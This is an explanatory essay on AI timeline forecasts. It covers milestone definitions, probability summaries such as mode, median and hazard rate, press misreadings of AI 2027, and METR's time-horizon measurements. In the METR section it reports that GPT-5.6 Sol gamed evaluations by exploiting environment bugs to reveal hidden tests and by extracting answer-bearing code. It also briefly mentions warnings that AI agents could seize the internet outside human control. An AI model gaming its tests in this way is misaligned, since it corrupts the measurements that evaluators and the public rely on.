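# Predictions that AI will transform the world within two years, and how to weigh them against longer forecasts

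## What the two-year predictions claim, and the terms needed to read them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing any job a person can do at a computer. A full timeline gives a probability for each year, but the public mostly hears single dates, which vary widely. Some heads of AI companies expect AI to match or pass human ability within two or three years, the president of one company believes it already has, and other well-informed forecasters name the late 2030s or the 2040s.

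### Who predicts what

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that he expects AGI in two to three years. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though speakers differ on how capable it must be. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, calculated that this means roughly 2028 or 2029. The Paper (澎湃新闻), a Shanghai news outlet, reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) that in April Hassabis had called AGI within five years very likely, and that in June, at Stanford's business school, he had given a range of three to five years, with an error of at most one year.

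Some of that shortening is due only to the passage of time. If Hassabis had kept to his June dates, mid-2029 to mid-2031, each end of the range would have been four months closer by October. He cut a year from the near end and two years from the far end, so the dates themselves also moved earlier, by about eight months and twenty months respectively. The exact sequence of his forecasts is uncertain because, as Kanchwala notes, other outlets report that he gave longer windows at events earlier in 2026.

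Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted nearer dates, and did so earlier. In January 2025 he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027", and 2026 is now nearly over. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes this passage in Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. In a February 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit, published by Anthropic, Amodei said such systems could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and would "almost certainly" arrive by 2030.

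His wording since then has been looser. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that what he calls powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, or "considerably further out". In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two. The scaling laws are the observed pattern that AI systems improve as developers train them with more computing power. Since September he has also argued that companies should slow down, which matters for how to read any date he gives.

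Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, now thinks AGI has arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he told reporters "I think we're there" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

Executives benefit from such expectations when they raise money, which is a fair reason to discount their dates somewhat. But people with no AI to sell also give early dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the most likely single year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

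Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is in the other camp. His median for the full automation of remote work is 2045, meaning he thinks there is a 50% chance it will happen by then. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. AI researchers' answers in surveys range even more widely, from years to centuries.

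### How "short" and "long" changed their meaning

Commentators usually sort these people by whether their timelines are short or long, but the meanings of these labels have changed. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner wrote about this change in an essay, and Ord discusses it for Forethought. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in about 10 to 20 years. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years, or perhaps even this century. Now people with short timelines talk about the next five years or less, and many firm believers in long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

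In 2020, a forecast that AGI would come in 2038 counted as short, though the date was 18 years away. In 2026 the same forecast counts as long, even though the date is now only 12 years away.

The terms "short timelines" and "long timelines" also used to imply advice. Short timelines meant that preparation might take as long as the wait and should begin at once, while long timelines meant that work on controlling advanced AI was premature. A forecast called "long" today would once have been short enough to justify starting that work, so someone who hears the term and concludes that there is nothing yet to do has misread the forecast. Ord reports that on the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period. The passing of time explains only five years of that 45-year drop. It is therefore better to ask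 which year a forecast gives than to rely on the labels.

### The milestones in order

A year means little until the speaker says what is supposed to happen in it. Four milestones cover most of the public debate.

- An **automated coder** exists once a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This bar is higher than it sounds. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies, but a company can hand over most of its code and still depend on its engineers for the remainder.
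- **Top-expert-dominating AI** equals or surpasses the leading human experts in nearly every cognitive task, so in law, biology and management as well as in programming.
- **Superintelligence** is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters call the period between the automation of AI research and superintelligence the takeoff, and disagree about whether it would last months or many years.
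- **Transformative AI** changes civilisation. Ord's examples are AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable.

The order of the first three follows almost by logic alone. Coding is a cognitive task, so an AI that equals top experts at nearly everything will be able to replace programmers, and an AI far better than the experts must already have reached their level. Transformative AI has no fixed place in that order because it is defined by its effects on the world. It could come decades after superintelligence if institutions and factories respond slowly, or before it if weaker systems put enough people out of work.

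The terms that company leaders use do not match these four exactly. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He has proposed an "Einstein Test," in which a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did by 1915. Few human experts in any field would pass a comparable test, so his AGI is at or above the top-expert level.

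Amodei's definition of powerful AI is at least as demanding. He defines it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, and it carries out tasks of days or weeks without supervision, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The number of copies and their speed are part of the definition, so a brilliant model that was slow and expensive to run would not meet it.

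Other forecasts are about the labour market. Erdil's 2045 forecast concerns remote work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human, in any white-collar role. OpenAI's definition, systems that are generally smarter than humans, is among the loosest.

So Brockman could announce in September that AGI had arrived, and Hassabis could say seven weeks later that it was two or three years off, without the two disagreeing about what any existing model can do. In a press briefing quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman himself called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and pointed out that the term no longer triggers anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Siegler concludes that the word has become a marketing term.

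The same thing can happen in private conversation. Suppose Anna and Ben both expect an automated coder in 2028, top-expert-dominating AI in 2030, superintelligence in 2032, and a doubled rate of technological progress in 2037. When someone asks them when advanced AI will arrive, Anna, who works on software, says 2028, and Ben, who is an economist, says 2037. Their answers differ by nine years only because they use "advanced AI" to mean different milestones.

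The same speaker can also change milestones between statements. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that a model that seems like a generally well-educated human during an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. In early 2025 he again spoke of two or three years, this time for the country of geniuses. Sceptics say the predicted date keeps moving back. His defenders answer that holding a good conversation and doing original research are different achievements. Either reading is possible because he described the first milestone vaguely and hedged both dates.

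Ord thinks AGI is a useful concept even though it is vague. He compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning a route from the valley benefit from knowing that they will pass through cloud, and can pack ropes for it, even though no one can say exactly where the cloud begins. Similarly, the concept of AGI is most useful when AGI is far off and becomes less useful as the threshold gets close. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the frontier models of that time should already count as AGI. Ord sets the bar slightly higher but accepts that the matter is debatable. For planning, he prefers the transformative threshold because most people would want their plans to have worked by then.

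### Three questions for any headline

A prediction that something could happen is harder to test than a prediction that it probably will. In September 2026 Amodei warned that large numbers of AI agents acting outside human control could seize the internet, and that this might be "as little as" half a year away, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. "Could" and "as little as" describe the earliest timing he finds credible, and a reader can't tell from them whether he thinks the chance is 2% or 40%. No outcome would prove the warning false, because it also allows for six months in which nothing happens. Events can, by contrast, count against his January 2025 statement, because he said "most likely" in 2026 or 2027.

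Claims about what could happen and claims about what is likely are often mistaken for a disagreement. People worried about AI, and people excited by it, say that it could transform the world in just a few years. More conservative voices say that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord points out for Forethought that both can be true, as they are in his own forecast, which gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance within five years and a median date of 2038. The first group emphasizes the early years because of how much would be at stake in them, while the second reports the plain odds. *AI 2027* was meant as an illustrative early scenario, but many media outlets made the same mistake and reported it as a firm prediction. Asking forecasters for a percentage avoids this confusion.

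A prediction can be about what AI will be able to do or about how the world will change as a result. Hassabis's two to three years refers to a capability. In June, according to 澎湃新闻, he separately described the effect as ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, or a century of change in a decade. If that decade starts in 2028 or 2029, it ends in 2038 or 2039. A headline that AI will change the world in two years combines his date for the capability with his description of the effect.

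Amodei also separates the arrival of powerful AI from its effects. He thinks powerful AI might be a year or two away, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says AI "could" cure most major diseases in five to ten years. Drug development shows why the effects may take longer. Amodei notes that a candidate drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory system, and he expects AI to overload that system unless governments reform it. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis also runs, split off from DeepMind in 2021 to turn AI advances in biology into medicines, and it planned to begin its first human trial only by the end of 2026. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, quotes him as saying, "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust." Even a superintelligent system would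 have to wait for physical processes to finish.

Capability claims still matter, because a system that can break into banks or design pathogens is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if economic growth has not changed. But evidence for a capability date, such as a steep rise in test scores, supports an effect date only when combined with an argument about how quickly the capability will produce the effect.

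**Does it assume that nobody slows down?** Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has made its forecasts on the condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government held back development, the forecasts would no longer apply, so the slowdown would not prove them wrong. The group's earlier supporting documents implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Its older and newer numbers may therefore not be directly comparable.

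The condition matters more than it did a year ago, because some in the industry now propose slowing down. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. So far the concrete step is small. In a follow-up essay, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Amodei promises that for 14 days after training each frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström, a mathematician who wants the race stopped altogether, finds this hopelessly inadequate. If, as he supposes for argument's sake, there are six more generations of models once AI begins to improve itself, the waits would total 84 days. The promise alone would hardly shift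 a forecast stated in years, though legislation might.

Turning a conditional forecast into an ordinary one requires two more numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2029 if development proceeds at full technical speed. She also gives a 25% chance of a serious slowdown, which she thinks would lower the chance of an automated coder by that date to 10%. Her overall forecast is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10%, or 32.5%.

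Predictions can also depend on conditions about the technology. In June 2026, Amodei called his predicted outcome "likely" if the scaling laws continue. A reader who gives that condition even odds should consider the outcome a good deal less likely than he does.

### Mode, median, 80% interval and hazard rate

Once a forecaster has named a milestone and a condition, the rest of the forecast is a set of probabilities, which people summarise in different ways. Suppose that in December 2026 someone gives the following invented probabilities for when top-expert-dominating AI will arrive.

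| Period | Chance that it arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% | 20% |
| 2029 | 14% | 42% | 19% |
| 2030 | 10% | 52% | 17% |
| 2031–2045 | 38% | 90% | about 10% a year |
| After 2045, or never | 10% | | |

The mode is the most likely year, here 2028. The median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%, here 2030. The 80% interval runs from the year by which the chance reaches 10% to the year by which it reaches 90%, here 2027 to 2045. This leaves a 20% chance that the true date falls outside the interval.

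All three describe the same beliefs, but each could lead to a quite different news story. The mode is the most likely to mislead. This forecaster's most likely year is 2028, yet she thinks there is a 72% chance that the milestone won't arrive by the end of that year. Kokotajlo's published forecast has much the same shape. In the version that Ord discusses for Forethought, the mode is 2028 with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, the median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord objects to single numbers because listeners hear "four years" as "between three and five" and think they can start complaining in the named year if nothing has happened. Amodei's "most likely" is similarly ambiguous. It may mean that he gave 2026 and 2027 together more than half of his probability, or only that he gave them more than any other pair of years.

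The hazard rate is the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. As of December 2026, the chance of arrival is 28% for 2027 and 2028 combined, and 14% for 2029. If the milestone has not arrived by the start of 2029, the 28% is ruled out and 72% remains. The hazard rate for 2029 is therefore 14 divided by 72, or about 19%.

Even if the hazard stays at 10% a year from 2031 onward, the chance that the milestone arrives in a particular year, as seen from 2026, falls from about 5% for 2031 to about 1% for 2045. It falls because the milestone will probably have arrived before 2045, not because it becomes harder to reach.

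## Reading a forecast as a probability for each year

Kokotajlo publishes a full distribution for top-expert-dominating AI, so anyone can convert his forecast into a chance for each year. The early-2026 version is no longer his view. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, gave much earlier dates. The early-2026 version is still a useful example because Ord has described it in detail, its shape is typical of published forecasts, and several newspapers misread it in instructive ways.

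### Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term

For Forethought, Ord split the distribution by US presidential term. It gives a 28% chance that the milestone arrives before the current term ends in January 2029, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later.

These figures imply a 72% chance of no arrival during the current term, which had about three years to run. If the hazard rate is the same each year, the chance of no arrival in a single year is the cube root of 0.72, or about 0.90, so the hazard rate is about 10% a year.

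The next term begins with 72% of the probability left. Arrival during that term accounts for 35 of those 72 points, or 49%, which leaves a 51% chance that it doesn't arrive in those four years. The fourth root of 0.51 is about 0.85, so the hazard is about 15% a year. The third term begins with 37% left, and arrival during that term accounts for 13 of those 37 points, so the hazard is about 10% a year.

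| Period | Chance of arrival, seen from early 2026 | Probability left at the start | Chance of arrival if it has not come before | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 100% | 28% | about 10% a year |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 72% | 49% | about 15% a year |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 37% | 35% | about 10% a year |
| January 2037 to the end of 2050 | at most 14% | 24% | at most 58% | at most about 6% a year |

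The last row follows from the 80% interval. The interval's upper end is after 2050, so at least 10% of the probability must fall after that year.

The hazard peaks in the next term, although the most likely year, 2028, falls in the current one. Seen from early 2026, the chance per year drops slightly, from an average of 9.3% in the current term to 8.75% in the next. But the hazard rises because it is each year's chance divided by the chance that the event hasn't happened yet, which is 72% when the next term starts.

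The most likely presidential term also differs from the term that contains the most likely year. The next term is more likely mainly because it has four years, while the current one had only three left. One journalist could therefore write that Kokotajlo expects the milestone in 2028, and another that he expects it under the next president, and both would be reporting the mode of the same forecast, one by year and the other by term.

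The median also doesn't show how the probability is spread across the years. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, gives Kokotajlo's median as December 2030. A hypothetical second forecaster could have the same median but be much more certain about the timing, giving only a 5% chance of arrival by January 2029 and 90% by January 2033. Her hazard would be below 2% a year until 2029 and then average about 43% a year. She could reasonably prepare slowly for the first three years, but Kokotajlo could not, because he sees about a one-in-ten chance of arrival in each of them.

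Suppose December 2030 then passes without the milestone. Kokotajlo had given that outcome a 50% chance, so it would hardly refute his forecast. His new median would be the date by which his old distribution reached 75%, which is in late 2036, since it reaches 76% in January 2037. He would start saying "2036" without having changed his mind about anything, and people who had taken 2030 for a deadline would accuse him of moving it.

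### Why most forecasts have an early peak and a long tail

Other forecasters' distributions look much the same. Ord compares three from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, for the year when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. All three rise quickly to a peak and then trail off over decades. They differ in how widely they are spread over time, and they overlap a good deal despite very different medians. The community forecast on Metaculus has the same shape.

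One reason for the shape is that a waiting time has a lower limit but no upper one. If a forecaster's best guess is five years, the actual wait can be at most five years shorter, but it could be fifty years longer. Another reason is that computing power and the efficiency of AI methods grow multiplicatively, so researchers forecast their growth as factors per year. A mistake about those factors tends to double or halve the wait, and doubling adds more years than halving removes.

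Slower growth in later years stretches the forecast's tail further. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that when arrival looks later, the uncertainty is spread over more years, partly because computing power and the human research workforce will be growing more slowly by then. For example, a forecaster might not know whether the milestone needs a certain amount of effective computing power or ten times as much. Her uncertainty spans one year if effective computing power is growing tenfold a year, but more than three years if it is only doubling each year.

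The standard curve with these properties is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. It is defined by the median wait *M* and a spread σ. The most likely wait is *M* × e^(−σ²), which is always shorter than the median. With a median of five years and a σ of 1, the most likely wait is 1.8 years, the 80% interval runs from 1.4 to 18 years, and the average wait is over eight years. The yearly hazard rises to about 17% in the third year, after the peak of the curve, then falls to about 13% by the tenth year and 9% by the twentieth. Kokotajlo's distribution roughly follows this pattern but has an even longer tail.

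All of these curves have one peak, yet people often describe such forecasts as bimodal. Patel came close to doing so in June 2025, when he wrote that timelines to AGI are "very lognormal" and that "It's either this decade or bust" (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He immediately qualified the second claim, saying he meant a "lower marginal probability per year" after 2030. He expected the yearly chance to fall because companies cannot keep multiplying the computing power they use for training at the current rate.

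The catchy version does not fit his own numbers. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, so he thought "bust" at least as likely as "this decade" for that milestone. By "bust" he meant perhaps the 2030s or 2040s, which few people outside the field would call a bust.

Strictly, a forecast is bimodal only if the chance per year rises to a peak, falls, and then rises to a second peak. People also use the word loosely for any forecast that puts a lot of weight on both the next few years and much later ones. Such a forecast is coherent and usually has a single peak.

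### A fast world and a slow world

People who hold such a view often consider two possible worlds. In one, current methods are enough, or nearly enough, and the milestone could arrive in any year now. In the other, something important is missing. A simple version gives 30% weight to the fast world, where the hazard is 30% every year, and 70% to the slow world, where it is 3%.

The chance of arrival in the first year is 0.30 × 30% plus 0.70 × 3%, or 11.1%. If there is no arrival that year, the fast world becomes less likely, because arrival was much more probable there. It keeps 70% of its original weight, or 21 points out of 30, while the slow world keeps 97%, or 67.9 points out of 70. The fast world now makes up 21 of the remaining 88.9 points, about 24%, so the chance of arrival in the second year, given none in the first, is 0.24 × 30% plus 0.76 × 3%, or about 9%.

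| Year | Weight on the fast world at the start | Hazard rate | Chance of arrival that year, seen from the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 24% | 9.4% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 18% | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 14% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 10% | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 2% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

After two years without arrival, the fast world's weight has fallen from 30% to about 18%, and by the fifth year the overall hazard is about half its first-year level. It falls because each year without arrival makes it more likely that we are in the slow world, even though the hazard within each world stays the same and AI gets no harder to build. A forecaster can therefore expect the yearly chance to fall without believing that limits on chips, power or money will slow progress, though such limits would make it fall faster.

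The median also moves a long way. If the first year is 2027, the forecaster starts with a median in 2038. If the milestone has not arrived two years later, her median is in 2045, seven years later than before. Someone who followed only the medians would conclude that she had changed her mind. This calculation uses only the fact that the milestone has not arrived. By the end of 2028 she would also know a great deal about how capable AI had become, and that evidence could easily outweigh the two years of waiting and move her median earlier or later.

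The forecast has only one peak, in the first year. In the fast world, the chance of arrival in each year is 0.7 times the chance in the year before, and in the slow world it is 0.97 times. Both sequences fall every year, so their weighted sum does too, whatever the weights. The forecast looks bimodal only in the loose sense that it gives about a 19% chance of arrival within two years and about a 49% chance of a wait longer than twelve.

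Changing the weights therefore can't produce a second peak. For that, there has to be a reason for the milestone to come at roughly a particular time in the slow world. Suppose the fast world stays the same, but the slow world has to wait for a breakthrough that the forecaster expects around 2045, on a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. The overall chance then starts at 9% for 2027, drops to about 1.2% for 2034, and rises to 5.6% for 2045. The hazard rises more steeply, from under 2% in 2034 to about 15% in 2045, because most of the probability falls in the years before 2045.

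A forecaster who believes this should become less worried for about a decade and then more worried again, whereas under the first mixture she should only become less worried. The difference matters a good deal, and the word "bimodal" could describe either belief.

Few people have grounds to date a breakthrough that nobody has made. Someone who thinks that one missing idea could turn up in any year has the flat hazard of the original slow world, with no second peak. The case for a second peak is stronger if several ideas must come in order. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* describes a view on which AGI needs a set of significant ideas about intelligence, many of which depend on earlier ones. If five such ideas are still missing and each takes four years on average after the last, the most likely wait is 16 years, and arrival within the first two or three years is very unlikely.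 That puts a second peak in the 2040s, or earlier if fewer ideas are missing. The essay claims that humanity still lacks some of the ideas it needs, "though not super strongly".

### How the press read *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes superhuman AI arriving in 2027, which was earlier than the team's median forecasts even when it was published. Scott Alexander, a co-author, said so that day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for the start of rapid self-improvement by AI had moved to 2028 while they were writing, but they kept 2027 because it was still his mode (the single most likely year) and because changing the story would have been annoying. Others on the team had later medians, so Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that there was about a 20% chance of events moving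 at least that fast.

The forecasters who contributed to the project's research also disagreed with each other. Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* lists their median forecasts for a superhuman coder, a somewhat higher bar than an automated coder. The medians were 2028 for Nikola Jurkovic, 2030 for Eli Lifland and 2033 for the forecasting group FutureSearch.

In January 2026 several outlets reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction. According to *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the Irish Examiner's version of a *Guardian* story, the team now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and had set 2034 as the horizon for superintelligence. The old date is a mode and the new ones come from a model run with median settings, so part of the apparent delay comes from summarising a skewed curve in two different ways.

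The change was smaller when the same measure is compared over time. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. In January 2026, it was December 2030, a delay of two to three years. His mode moved by about one year, from 2027 to 2028. The newspapers were right that he had become less sure AGI would arrive early, and the same article quotes him saying that his timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". But a reader who compared 2027 with 2034 would have thought he had added seven years.

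The AI Futures Project objected to this comparison in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror*. It also objected that all four had attributed the default dates on its website to Kokotajlo. Those dates, which probably include the 2034 date, came from running the group's model with every parameter set to Lifland's median.

Such a run can mislead even as a statement of Lifland's views, because combining medians does not generally give the median of the result. Suppose research has two stages, one after the other, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, which suggests a total of four. But only four of the nine equally likely combinations finish within four years, and the median total is ten. A single nine-year stage brings the total to at least ten years, and the chance that at least one stage takes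 nine years is more than half.

Scenario writers face the same problem. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, each continuing from the last. A story built from likely steps tends to finish earlier than its authors' median forecasts, because it leaves out the long delay that will probably occur somewhere along the way.

*AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an article in *Inc*, went furthest. It opens by saying Kokotajlo predicted that the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, AI kills everyone in only one of the two endings, by mid-2030. The writer treated the most likely year for an early step as certain and moved human extinction to that year.

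*AI 2027* itself contributed to the outlets' confusion. Its introduction calls the scenario a "best guess" and gives predictive accuracy as the goal, and its title includes a year. A footnote gave the difference between the authors' mode and their medians, but the foreword had no plain warning until November 2025, more than seven months after publication. By then the scenario had a large audience, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group concedes that it had not shown its old medians or its new mode prominently. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland said the team had tried to write what it thought most likely, and that for the dates "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

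Corrections had little effect. In a comment on the forum version of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a co-author wrote that the group had emailed each publication and that only one replied, denying that anything was wrong.

Almost all of this coverage also left out the interval. The columnist Ross Douthat introduced his interview with Kokotajlo by saying the forecast suggested that "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027, and gave no later date. The Independent did better, reporting that Kokotajlo now said "around 2030" and that a lot of uncertainty remained. But readers could take "a lot of uncertainty" to mean two years on either side, when his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. An editor with room for one more fact could have printed that range or the 27% chance of arrival by the end of 2028.

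In November 2026, ten months after the stories about a delay, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". This time the forecasters had changed their minds by a lot, but "as soon as" again gives only the early end of the range. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, a lower bar than superintelligence, will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development, which also means a 35–65% chance that it will not.

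## Testing the case that AI research will be automated within two or three years

Most forecasts of drastic change before 2030 depend on AI taking over the work of the people who build AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect later milestones to follow quickly once that happens, so they put most of their effort into predicting when it will. The evidence improved a good deal during 2026. Forecasters now have tests of AI on much longer tasks, findings from an outside evaluator that spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and surveys and experiments on how much AI speeds up researchers.

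### How METR measures a time horizon

Many of these forecasts start from the time horizon, a measure of AI ability in units of human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

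The chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls with length. Suppose *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1, so that doubling the length halves the odds of success. The model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks but reaches 99% only on tasks of about five minutes. For a company that needs near-perfect work from an unsupervised system, the five-minute figure matters more than the eight-hour one. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other.

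The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. A second attempt also won't necessarily fix half of the failures. When GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

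METR's first results, from March 2025, covered models released since 2019 and showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days (just over four months) for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists these horizons in his newsletter *Import AI 455*: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, about six hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

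Part of that acceleration may come from the choice of tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian re-analysed METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models went through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which makes growth in those years look faster than it was. But growth did not slow afterwards. On METR's newer task set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes that November. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or less than four months per doubling.

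The human times are also uncertain. METR timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time matters more for dating a milestone, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts a forecast by only about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a pattern that could also bias the doubling time.

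A more serious objection is that AI companies train their models on the same kinds of task that METR uses to test them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, and that most of these were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. Solving one or two more of them raised a model's time horizon considerably. OpenAI had openly targeted both skills, so a rising horizon might reflect progress in the skills companies train for and much less progress in others.

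### When the models outran the tasks

METR (2026) wrote in a February progress report that even its enlarged task set was nearly saturated. METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR researcher David Rein warned, as Understanding AI reported, that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

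In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate for that model was at least 16 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks took people that long.

METR (2026) could not reliably measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated too often. On some tasks it exploited bugs in the test environment to reveal hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if those runs were excluded, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success, but did not consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap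 of more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at recent rates.

The lack of long tasks is less of a problem now. METR published its next set of results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the results include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

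Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which remains useful when any one test becomes too easy. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. The AI Futures Project estimates that scores are currently rising by about 15 points a year, so Astra's lead over Sol amounts to about three months of progress. On software benchmarks alone, which are more relevant to a forecast about coding, Fable 5.1 was ahead by 167 to 164.

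*METR Time Horizons* notes that the index began rising about twice as fast in early 2024, when growth in time horizons also sped up. That makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks explains the acceleration. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures consist largely of tests with checkable answers, the kind of problem companies train their models on. Neither measure alone shows when AI research will no longer need people, since nobody knows what score or time horizon that requires.

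### The August 2026 model and its three anchors

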